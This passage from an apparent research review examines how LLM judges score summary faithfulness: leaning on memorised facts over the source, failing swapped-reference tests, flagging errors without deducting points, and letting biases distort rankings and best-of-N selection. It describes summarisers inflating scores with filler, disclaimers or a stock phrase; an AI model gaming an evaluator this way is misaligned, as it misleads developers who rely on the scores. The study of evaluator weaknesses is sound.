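| Altered source | False, but agrees with the source | True, but conflicts with the source |

A judge that relied only on the source would score supported summaries above unsupported ones by the same margin whether the source was factual or altered. GPT-4o-mini's margin was smaller when the source was altered (p < 0.001). It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases with an altered source, compared with 0.2% with a factual one.

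Reversals were about 15 times as frequent, but that amounts to only 29 more per 1,000 cases. In about 97% of cases, the true but unsupported summary was not rated higher. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the narrower gap, but even a tiny effect can produce a low p-value if the sample is large.

The test was also simpler than scoring a real summary. Ramprasad and Wallace describe the altered sources as edited Wikipedia articles, but according to *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the claims are single sentences built from Wikidata, a database of facts, and a Llama 3 model wrote the supporting passages. A judge may find it easier to follow a passage written to support one claim than to check a long summary against a long report.

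Errors in the dataset could account for some of the reversals. Su and colleagues used a classifier to discard altered passages that didn't contradict the factual ones, and a manual check of 200 examples found the classifier more than 95% accurate. If a few altered passages still supported the true claim, the judge would have been right to score that claim highly. Because the reversal rate was only 3.1%, even a few such passages would affect it noticeably.

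A narrower gap can arise because the judge scores true additions too high, which rewards a summariser for adding facts from memory. It can also arise because the judge scores summaries too low when they faithfully repeat a source's mistakes, which penalises a summariser for doing its task correctly.

### Scoring without the source

In the first version of the paper, Ramprasad and Wallace compared the judge's scores with and without the source and found similar distributions. This is only weak evidence that the judge relied on memory even when it had the source, because the distributions can match while the scores of individual summaries change. For example, if four summaries score 90, 80, 40 and 30 with the source, and 30, 40, 80 and 90 without it, the distributions are identical but the ranking is reversed.

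Comparing the two scores for each summary would be better, but even close agreement would be hard to interpret because most true statements in ordinary summaries are also supported. A judge that scores by plausibility will therefore often give the same score as one that carefully checks the summary against the source.

A more informative test removes only the evidence the judge relied on. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a document supported or refuted a claim and had them cite the relevant sentences. They then used software to delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this four times. Once the evidence is gone, the right answer is that there isn't enough information.

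The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy GPT-4o-mini kept after the deletions. Ideally, both would be zero.

| Claims | Accuracy with full evidence | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general facts, Wikipedia) | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| SciFact (scientific papers) | 83.4% | 37% | 1% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate, Wikipedia) | 65.5% | 25% | 3% |
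| Check-COVID (scientific and medical sources) | 88.6% | 34% | 3% |

The figures after one deletion probably overstate the role of memory, because other sentences in the document may still support the claim. After four deletions, the model rarely gave its original verdicts except on FEVER. FEVER's claims concern general facts from Wikipedia, which a model is likely to have learned, so this pattern is consistent with the model relying on memory. It could also arise if FEVER's documents repeat their facts more often.

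### Swapped reference answers

The largest effects come from question answering, where a judge often compares an answer with a short reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade answers against them. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, they changed the reference from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", so a judge following the instructions should pass "Bing Russell" and fail "Shere Khan".

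GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points across four datasets when the wrong references were drawn at random from the same category, and by 8 to 22 points when they were plausible. The plausible references are arguably the fairer test, because a judge given a random one such as "Bing Russell" could reasonably suspect a typing error in the reference. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points.

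However, average accuracy does not distinguish between two different mistakes. The results below are for random swaps on NaturalQuestions-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. An ideal judge would score 0, 0 and 100.

| Judge | False answer accepted, true reference | True answer accepted, swapped reference | Matching false answer accepted, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 8.3% | 26.8% |
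| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 8.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 25.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.9% | 35.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.2% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B with reasoning | 3.6% | 29.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 7.4% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. It seldom accepted true answers that contradicted the reference. Accepting such answers would let a summariser score well by adding facts from memory. GPT-5 almost always accepted matching answers, and most of its remaining errors were accepting true answers that contradicted the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B was more accurate overall than the ordinary version, but it accepted nearly six times as many of these true but contradictory answers.

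### Belief and familiarity

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges' own beliefs explained the drop. For questions that a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced the reference answer with the judge's wrong answer. Accuracy then hardly fell, so the judges could follow the grading instructions when the reference matched their beliefs. This is the study's strongest evidence that those beliefs cause the errors. However, a judge's own wrong answer is likely to be more plausible than a randomly chosen name, which may explain part of the difference.

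Judges did worse when the swapped reference named a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named an obscure one. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because models have stronger associations with famous people. But fame may also make an absurd answer easier to spot, since a judge with a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson can use it to reject the claim that he played the Elephant Man.

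These comparisons vary how well known the substituted person is, not how well known the correct fact is. FreshQA sorts questions by how quickly their answers change, so its results bear more directly on the fact itself. Judges followed the swapped reference more closely for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones, presumably because they had weaker beliefs about the fast-changing ones. Judges could therefore be more likely to depart from a source that gives an outdated population figure than from one that gives last week's petrol price, even if both are wrong by the same proportion.

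### Prompts that try to prevent it

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to GPT-4o's prompt. With the standard prompt, random swaps on NaturalQuestions-Open lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.3 points. Telling the model to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the drop to 22.5 points, while adding worked examples reduced it only to 33.3.

Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 40.3 points, and taking a majority vote over several such attempts increased it to 42.7. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had relied on its own knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan. With plausible swaps, though, reasoning reduced the drop from 13.0 points to 8.1.

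Training seems to work better. Deng and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on FEVER claims and their evidence. It reached 96.2% accuracy and still kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. They trained another copy on the same claims both with and without the evidence, labelling the versions without it as lacking enough information. This copy reached 95.7% accuracy and kept only about 1% of it after the same deletion.

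The comparison slightly favors the second method, because the first copy never saw an example where it should withhold a verdict, which may partly explain why it kept giving verdicts without evidence. The second copy also scored lower on Climate-FEVER with the evidence in place, at 74.9% against 84.5% for the first. But it learned to withhold its verdict when the evidence was missing, and none of Lee and colleagues' prompts reliably made GPT-4o do this in the equivalent situation.

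### From reference answers to source documents

Lee and colleagues did not test summarisation, where the problem could be smaller or larger because a source document differs from a reference answer.

A judge has more reason to follow a source than a reference answer, because a source gives context and may repeat its main facts, while a reference answer is usually a few words with no supporting detail. Su and colleagues found something similar in question answering. Given only a passage that contradicted their memory, all 12 models followed the passage more often than their memory.

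A summary contains many claims, and its source often neither supports nor contradicts a true addition. For example, nothing in the council report contradicts the claim that the footbridge opened in 1911. The judge has to notice that the fact appears nowhere in the document, which is harder than seeing that "Shere Khan" and "Bing Russell" are different names. The ConflictBank and swapped-reference tests both use contradictions, so they provide little evidence about this case. The evidence-deletion test comes closer, because it removes the claim's support from the document without contradicting it.

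Newer judges have also scored longer texts against supplied facts. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had models turn lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names and dates swapped in from elsewhere, and some had invented ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 rated how faithfully each text followed its list, from 1 to 5, without being told which kind of list it came from.

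On 648 texts that people had also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by an average of 0.35 points when the facts were true, 0.25 when they were invented, and 0.16 when they were swapped. One would expect a difference in this direction if familiar facts raised Kimi's scores, but the gap between true and swapped facts is only 0.19 points.

The subjects were obscure, which may have kept the effect small. In a separate test on 540 of the texts, Kimi wrongly labelled 44% of the true ones as counterfactual, so its background knowledge was often unreliable. The effect also varied by judge. Across the matched texts, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored those with swapped facts 0.177 points below those with true ones, while Kimi's difference was 0.049. Kochelka and colleagues warn that a developer using only DeepSeek as a judge could mistake its bias for a fault in the models that wrote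 the texts.

### Conflicting instructions

Some judges accept claims based on outside knowledge because their prompts instruct them to. The faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating answers to business questions, instructs the judge to check whether retrieved passages support each claim, but also to mark common knowledge as supported. Under that rule, a judge could accept "The world's population has passed 8 billion" even if the source gives 7 billion. The prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) instead classes a fact as hallucinated if only outside knowledge supports it.

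The right instruction depends on the task. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, count it as a success when a fact-checker keeps a correct verdict despite misleading evidence, but the same behaviour is an error when a model is judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. A model tuned to resist misinformation could therefore be a worse judge of summaries, though none of these studies tested that.

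A developer who wants to allow useful additions can score them separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of answers about places, first checks whether a claim comes from the supplied text. An outside claim counts as "recall" if it is correct, and as hallucination if it is false, unverifiable or in conflict with the text. Under these rules, the footbridge's opening date would be recall, and the updated population figure would be a hallucination because the source gives a different number.

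## Whether judges notice a problem and still score it highly

Most of the tests so far recorded only a judge's score or verdict. When a judge gives a falsified summary the same score as the original, it may have missed the error, or described it in the explanation but not lowered the score. A judge that misses errors needs to check the text more accurately, while one that describes them may only need clearer instructions about how much to deduct.

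Researchers can't directly observe whether a model has noticed a problem, so they usually look for flagging, which means that the judge's explanation describes something in the text as wrong or manipulative.

### Four outcomes

A judge can flag an error or not, and it can lower the score or not, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Score falls | Score does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Error flagged | Found and penalised | Found but not penalised |
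| Error not flagged | Penalised without a stated reason | Apparently missed |

Suppose a researcher rewrites 200 summaries so that each contains one new error, and a judge scores and explains every version. The judge flags 120 of the errors, and 30 of those 120 rewrites keep their original score. The rest of this invented example looks like this:

| | Score fell | Score unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
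| Flagged | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The judge failed to penalise 25% of the errors it flagged (30 of 120). The same 30 rewrites are 15% of the whole set, and 33% of the 90 whose score did not change. The 33% is more useful than the 25% to a developer who wants to know what share of missed penalties could be found by reading the judge's explanations. A study that reports any of these percentages has to give the denominator, most easily by printing the whole table.

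Separate totals for flagged errors and unchanged scores don't show how often a judge flagged an error without lowering the score. If a paper tested 200 errors and reported only that the judge flagged 120 and left 90 scores unchanged, the overlap could be anything from 10 to 90. The judge could then have left between 8% and 75% of its flagged errors unpenalised.

Researchers also need to check whether each flag refers to the planted error, and to count how often the judge flags unaltered summaries.

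### Remarks on filler phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace's results suggest that the GPT-4 judge penalised the errors it found, rather than recognising manipulation and rewarding it anyway. When they prompted the judge to explain its scores, it labelled the filler misleading in "several instances", and its average score for padded summaries also fell. Ramprasad and Wallace attribute the fall to the judge's strict adherence to the prompt.

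The judge's inflated scores came from the disclaimers, for which Ramprasad and Wallace reported no flags. The study therefore does not by itself show a judge noticing a problem and still giving a high score.

Even for the filler, the evidence is imprecise. "Several instances" is a count without a total, and the fall in score is an average over many summaries, so some of the flagged summaries may have kept their scores.

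### Errors mentioned only in the explanation

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives better counts, but for answers to general questions and instructions rather than summaries. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers and then altered them to make a test set called FBI, and students checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 were worse than the original and 516 had changes that should not affect the score.

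The factual part of the set has 483 answers with errors such as a wrong name, or 1887 instead of 1987. There is no source document, so a judge scoring a single answer must rely on what it learned in training. With a basic prompt for a score and an explanation, GPT-4 Turbo gave 54% of these answers the same score as the correct version. GPT-3.5 Turbo then checked whether the explanations for the unchanged scores mentioned any mistake.

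Doddapaneni and colleagues repeated this with three more detailed prompts. One told the judge to score only for hallucination, one supplied a scoring rubric, and one did both.

| Prompt | Score fell | Score unchanged | Unchanged, but explanation reported a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 220 | 260 | 21 (8%) |
| With rubric | 131 | 352 | 31 (9%) |
| Hallucination only | 127 | 356 | 111 (31%) |
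| Hallucination only, with rubric | 114 | 369 | 78 (21%) |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that reading the explanations helps only marginally, which is true of the basic prompt but not of the hallucination prompt. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lowered the score for 220 answers containing errors, and its explanations reported a mistake in another 21, for a total of 241. With the hallucination prompt, it lowered the score for only 127, but its explanations reported a mistake in another 111, for a total of 238. It may have found about as many errors with either prompt but deducted points for fewer of them with the hallucination prompt.

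That reading assumes the remarks were about the planted errors, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not check whether they were. A complaint about a vague sentence would also have counted. The tables cover only the answers with errors, so readers cannot subtract the complaints the judge would have made about correct answers. The 31% is best treated as an upper estimate.

The proportion also varied with the type of error. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 Turbo left the score unchanged for 124 answers with faulty reasoning or arithmetic, and it reported a mistake in its explanations for 47 of them (38%). For factual errors, the figure was 8%. This may be because a judge can find an arithmetic slip by working through the answer, but can detect a wrong date only if it has learned the right one.

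A consistency judge can see the source, so it is more like a judge with a reference answer. When Doddapaneni and colleagues supplied the correct answer, GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to only 53 of the 483 answers with factual errors. This test is more generous than the others because a score of 9 out of 10 counts as a detection. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and current models may well be better at both finding and penalising errors.

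### Deducting too little

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four newer models mark 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students. They gave the models a reference solution and a marking scheme that set out what each step was worth, and prompted them to analyse the student's steps before giving a score.

Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human scores never differed by that much, so the marking scheme was reasonably clear.

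In one example, a student made an early algebra slip that doubled a term, then worked with the wrong function for the rest of the question. Gemini's comments labelled the slip a "Major Error", but Gemini still gave 11 points out of 14, where the expert gave 2, because it credited the later steps as sound work carried forward from a mistake. In another example, Gemini pointed out an incomplete proof and an error in a sum, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

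Gemini deducted some points in both cases, so neither quite belongs in the "found but not penalised" cell. In a third example, which comes closer, Gemini noted that a student had not written out the algebra for one step, but treated the step as implied and awarded all 14 points. The expert gave 9, partly because of other omissions that Gemini did not mention.

These are three of the four examples that Mao and colleagues chose to print, all from one model, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. The best evidence of frequency is a review of 64 answers that Gemini scored at least two points off. Reviewers attributed 26 of these (41%) to disagreement about how severely to penalise a mistake. In the rest, Gemini was mostly too lenient about logical gaps or missing steps.

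When the prompt included an explicit verification step, the share of answers that Gemini mis-scored by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. If Gemini had mainly been overlooking errors, this step should have improved its scoring somewhat. Mao and colleagues conclude from the printed cases that the problem lies less in finding errors than in how the model applies the marking scheme.

Teachers commonly credit work that follows from an earlier mistake, and another marking scheme might have allowed it here. Summary judges usually get much less guidance than the scheme used here provides, so a judge that describes an error and deducts two points out of 100 has not broken any instruction.

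### Objections for the wrong reason

A judge's flag is little evidence that it noticed a particular problem if the flag is about something else. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had models check whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force on a given date. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document, and returned a verdict with reasons chosen from a fixed list. Shah and colleagues counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge gave as a reason that another document had replaced it.

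Each judge assessed 48 outdated citations and 48 correct citations of the newer document:

| Judge | Outdated: any objection | Outdated: right reason | Correct: any objection | Correct: objection about being out of date or not yet published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 |

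Counting only the objections that give the right reason, rather than all objections, makes little difference for the outdated citations. It makes a large difference for the correct citations, because three of the judges objected to about two in five of those answers for reasons unrelated to the date. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question prompted these objections.

The gap also widens when the judge has less information. In a pilot, Gemini saw the citation but neither document. It objected to all 24 outdated citations, which would be a perfect result if every objection counted, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

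A judge's failure to object is also hard to interpret. In another test, the judges had both documents and a line from an amendment record that wrongly listed the older document as in force. Of 24 outdated citations, Gemini correctly caught 23 without the record but only 1 with it, and it raised no objection to the other 23. It may have overlooked the conflict between the record and the documents, or it may have resolved it in favour of the record.

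Shah and colleagues then added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons, and Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24. GPT-5.5 chose it for two, Gemma for three, and Claude for none. Gemini could evidently report many of the conflicts once the list included that reason, although it still never identified the older document as replaced. This exploratory run used a single wording, but it suggests that the "apparently missed" cell can include problems that a judge had no obvious way to report, particularly if the prompt requests only a number and a short comment.

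### Same verdict, different omission

Medical evaluation has a similar problem. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and clinicians judged whether a chatbot's answer to a patient's question left out anything important. The study tested completeness rather than consistency, but its method would also work for summaries.

In 8,725 cases, a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, and GPT-5 Mini compared their reasons. The judge's explanation covered the omission the clinician had named in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapped with it in 45.2%, and gave a different omission in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was the lack of advice on when to stop exercising and seek care.

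The exact percentages are uncertain. The judges separated complete answers from incomplete ones little better than chance, so some agreement on verdicts was bound to be accidental. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also labelled the reasons, with only a few hand-labelled examples to guide it.

The study also has direct evidence of judges noticing a problem but not acting on it. DeLucia and colleagues took answers that a clinician had called incomplete but a judge had passed, and sorted them by what the judge's explanation contained. They then added worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information to two of the prompts. With a simple three-point scale, the share of these errors in which the judge showed no awareness of the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, while the share in which it mentioned the omission but dismissed it as unimportant rose by almost the same amount,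 27.3 percentage points. With a more detailed five-point scale, the first share fell by 10 points and the second rose by 12.8.

The new prompt seems to have helped the judges find omissions, some of which they penalised and some of which they dismissed. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, caught 4% of the incomplete answers in one dataset with the original three-point prompt and 47% with the new one. The shares of overlooked and dismissed omissions count only the errors that remained, and there were fewer errors with the new prompt, so they don't show that it merely turned overlooked omissions into dismissed ones. As with the hallucination prompt in FBI, more remarks about problems did not bring an equal increase in penalties.

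### Can the explanations be trusted?

All of these counts rely on judges' explanations of their own scores. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested such explanations by having five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other.

Tapwal and colleagues then added a label to each summary. Some labels correctly said whether a language model or an older summarisation program had written it, some named the wrong one, and some were uninformative badges. The summaries stayed the same, so a sound judge would ignore the labels. The researchers measured how much the judge's explanation changed in cases where its verdict did not.

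The paper reports that explanations shifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this figure is hard to accept as it stands. By the paper's formula, unrelated texts would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.8 would mean that the two explanations were close to opposites. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. The paper's measure of whether an explanation favours the label has a similar problem. Mistral 7B had the highest value, about 0.43, but an explanation that leaned neither way would score 0.5.

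A second experiment gives more plausible figures. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of the two summaries with redundant text, which a judge might praise as detail. They compared the ordinary prompt with two alternatives. One named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. The other, called Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge write notes with quotations, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict.

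| Prompt | Shift in explanation when the verdict stayed the same | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14–0.18 | 30–55% |
| Four criteria | 0.22–0.28 | 48–70% |
| Evidence first | 0.08–0.11 | 15–26% |

The ranges cover the five models. Some shift is reasonable, since an honest explanation could well mention that one summary had become longer. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, the evidence-first prompt did better in every column. It also led the judges to declare a tie between equivalent summaries 82% to 94% of the time, compared with almost never under the ordinary prompt.

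Naming the criteria made matters worse, which is a little surprising. Part of the reason may be that the printed template for that prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have chosen its verdict before writing its reasoning about the criteria.

A judge's explanation can be right about the text even if it misrepresents how the judge reached its score. If a judge comments that the Dunsley summary has four damaged supports where the source has two, anyone can check the comment against the source. The comment shows that the model could identify the error when it wrote the comment, but not that it had identified the error when it produced the score, especially if the score came first.

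Tapwal and colleagues did not plant factual errors, so their results don't show whether an evidence-first prompt would reduce the number of errors that judges flag but don't penalise. Such a prompt would at least have the judge flag errors before giving a score, so the flags could affect it.

### Tracing a rating inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of its explanation. Vasava and Jiang did this for Themis and Prometheus, the two small trained judges discussed earlier. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer uses two components to update a list of numbers for every token. The attention component moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms the information at each token.

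Their main method is activation patching. It needs two versions of a summary that differ only in a planted error:

1. The judge rates the clean version, and software saves the internal numbers from every layer.
2. The judge rates the version with the error, normally with a lower result.
3. The software runs the flawed version again, but at one chosen layer and token it replaces the internal numbers with those from the clean run.
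4. If the rating moves back towards the clean one, the replaced numbers carried information about the error that affected the rating.

The size of the recovery is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $X$ measures the model's rating. Suppose the clean Dunsley summary gets 4.6, the flawed one gets 3.1, and replacing the numbers at one spot raises the flawed one to 4.3. The effect is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, so that spot accounts for most of the lost points.

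Vasava and Jiang planted eight kinds of error in news summaries, from spelling mistakes to swapped names and numbers, and found that the model processes all of them in much the same sequence. In layers 0 to 5, the error's effect is concentrated at the altered word. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carries information about the error to the last token of the prompt, where MLPs in later layers turn it into a rating.

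Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens to find the layer where the rating emerges. This technique applies the model's final output step to the numbers from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would print if it stopped there. In Themis, the rating tokens have almost no probability until about layer 22, and the rating emerges sharply at layer 26. In Prometheus, it emerges at layer 25.

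The models had most of this mechanism before they were trained as judges. Llama 3 8B, the general model from which Themis was trained, also passes information to the last token in the middle layers and forms a rating late, at layer 28. Judge training moved the rating two layers earlier and reduced the MLPs' contribution at the last token in the lower layers.

The activity in layers 0 to 5 may not be "noticing", because a model has to represent "four" differently from "two" whether or not it compares either with the source. The transfer to the last token is better evidence of noticing, because by then the difference between the two versions is affecting the rating.

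The study cannot explain errors that a judge notices but does not penalise, because Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs whose rating changed. They had a sound mathematical reason for this. Effects are divided by the difference between the two ratings, so a small difference exaggerates noise. If the clean summary gets 4.60 and the flawed one 4.58, the difference is 0.02, and random variation of 0.01 would look like a 50% effect.

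Two of the findings suggest how an error could register inside a model without lowering the rating. Vasava and Jiang switched off each of Themis's 1,024 attention heads in turn (a head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention component). In layers 10 and 11, some heads pushed the rating down in response to the error, while others pushed it back up. Prometheus also had a bias toward a rating of 5 that never disappeared completely. Upward pressure of either kind could cancel the error's effect if it were strong enough. This is speculation, because both findings come from cases in which the rating fell.

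To test this, a researcher could train a simple classifier, known as a probe, on the discarded pairs to distinguish flawed summaries from clean ones using the numbers at the last token. If the probe succeeded, information about the error would be present where the rating forms. The model might still not use that information, so the researcher would also need to alter it and see whether the rating changed.

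### Ratings hidden by rounding

A simpler internal measurement uses the probabilities that the model gives to each possible rating. A judge that prints a 5 may have given some probability to 4 and 3 as well. The expected rating averages over them:

$$X = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability of rating $r$. Vasava and Jiang used this measure in part of their tracing, following an earlier scoring method called G-Eval. These invented figures show how it could reveal a penalty that the printed rating conceals:

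| Summary | P(5) | P(4) | P(3) | Printed rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 | 4.9 |
| With the wrong number | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5 | 4.5 |

The error lowered the judge's expected rating by 0.4, which was not enough to change its most likely answer. Anyone who recorded only the printed rating would wrongly conclude that the judge had ignored the error.

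How much the expected rating adds to the printed one depends on the model. When Themis rated a flawed summary, the probability of its chosen rating rose to nearly 1 by the last layer, so the expected rating was almost the same as the printed one and added little. With Prometheus, the probability of the chosen rating peaked at about 0.5, so the expected rating adds more information.

Expected ratings also need a baseline, because a paraphrase with no error might move the probabilities by a similar amount. A drop of 0.4 would then be very weak evidence that the judge noticed a problem. Developers need access to the probabilities too, which not every commercial service provides.

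### Why a flagged error may not lower the score

There are at least four possible explanations for a flag that has no effect on the score, and more than one may apply.

The judge may be lenient, treating an error as too small to matter. This fits the mathematics examples and the dismissed medical omissions. Kwon's judge, described earlier, also passed notes that left out the source's uncertainty, saying that they kept the main fact. Leniency has the most direct support of the four possible reasons, but most of that support comes from the judges' own explanations, which may not reflect how they chose their scores.

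A coarse scoring scale may contribute to these high scores, but it is unlikely to be the main cause in Doddapaneni and colleagues' results. Their two rubric prompts used a scale of 1 to 3, on which a judge must deduct either a third of the marks for a minor problem or nothing. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 improved performance only slightly. Coarseness is an even weaker explanation for scores from 0 to 100, unless the judge uses only a few round numbers.

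The criterion may be too narrow to cover the problem, in which case the judge could be right not to deduct points. A missing fact, for example, is not a hallucination. In FBI, 111 mistakes appeared only in the explanations under the hallucination prompt. Of these, 20 came from answers with a fact removed, and leaving those scores unchanged is defensible. The other 91 came from answers with false statements, which the criterion plainly covers. A narrow criterion is a more convincing explanation for high scores on disclaimers, which make no claims.

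Finally, the judge may settle on a score first and find the error only when it writes its explanation. This is a strong possibility when the score comes first in the reply, as in the direct-assessment template. It doesn't account for the mathematics examples, in which the model was prompted to analyse the answer before scoring it.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving one judge the same flawed summaries several times and changing one part of the prompt each time:

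| Possible cause | Change to the prompt | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | State how many points each error costs | Flagged errors lose more points |
| Coarse scale | Replace 1 to 5 with 0 to 100 | Small deductions appear |
| Narrow criterion | State that this type of error counts | Deductions appear for that type only |
| Explanation written afterwards | Ask for quoted evidence before the score | Flags and deductions coincide more often |

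The same prompts would also have to run on unaltered summaries, because a stricter judge is not always more accurate. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a reference answer, it withheld full marks from 99% of the answers with factual errors, but also from 87% of the answers whose changes should have made no difference. A fixed deduction for every flag could have a similar effect. In the test of outdated citations, it would have lowered the scores of Gemini's correct answers in 22 of 48 cases.

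## Ranking, selecting and training with these scores

A weakness in a judge does more damage when its scores are used for selection or training than when they are used for ranking. A leaderboard only averages the scores of existing summaries. Selecting the highest-scoring of several summaries favors whatever the judge overrates, and training a model to write higher-scoring summaries reinforces it.

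### Ranking two summarisers

Suppose summariser A averages 0.80 over 1,000 articles and summariser B averages 0.77, and A really is slightly better. B then starts ending every summary with a stock phrase that raises its score by 0.10, about the same increase that filler suffixes produced with the specialised models in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. B's average rises to 0.87, so it leads by 0.07 although its summaries are no more accurate.

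If B used the phrase in 30% of its summaries, its average would rise by 0.03 and match A's. Using it more often would put B ahead. Scoring more articles wouldn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the 0.10 that the phrase adds to a summary's score. It would only make the wrong order look more certain. If A used the phrase as often as B, both averages would rise and the order would stay correct.

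The 0.10 comes from specialised metrics, but a prompted judge that favours some other habit would distort a ranking in the same way.

### Selecting the best of several summaries

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several summaries of one article and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the stock phrase appears in 10% of summaries, it raises the model's average score by only 0.01. Among eight summaries, though, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the phrase affects the score more than the real differences between the eight summaries do, it will appear in 57% of the summaries the developer keeps.

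Selection can also fail when nobody is gaming the score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's 0-to-100 scores with reference labels for four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, which many developers would accept, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg measured the practical value of the scores as recovery:

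$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, meaning that selecting by its scores gave about a fifth of the improvement that perfect selection would have. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. This can be misleading. In an invented example, two summaries of a short news item have true quality 0.95 and 0.90, and the judge gives both 90. Two summaries of a long report have true quality 0.60 and 0.50, and the judge gives both 60. The correlation over the four summaries is 0.98, but the judge's scores don't show which summary of either text is better.

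Ties like these were common in the real data. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs Landesberg compared were tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better, instead of scoring each separately, raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% and reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflated both methods' results, and direct comparison did not always help when there were four candidates.

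The study measured the general quality of chat responses. Ties could be at least as common among summaries of one article, which may differ by a single wrong number, but this is a guess. Pairwise judging can also be swayed by a confident tone, as described earlier. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation may still be appropriate for ranking whole models over many prompts.

A model's separate scores can contradict its own pairwise choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores did so in 23.3% of cases, including those where it gave two responses the same score but preferred one. Using a finer scale and the expected rating described in the previous section (the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities) reduced the conflicts to 14.9% without making the judge less accurate.

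### Training on the share of supported sentences

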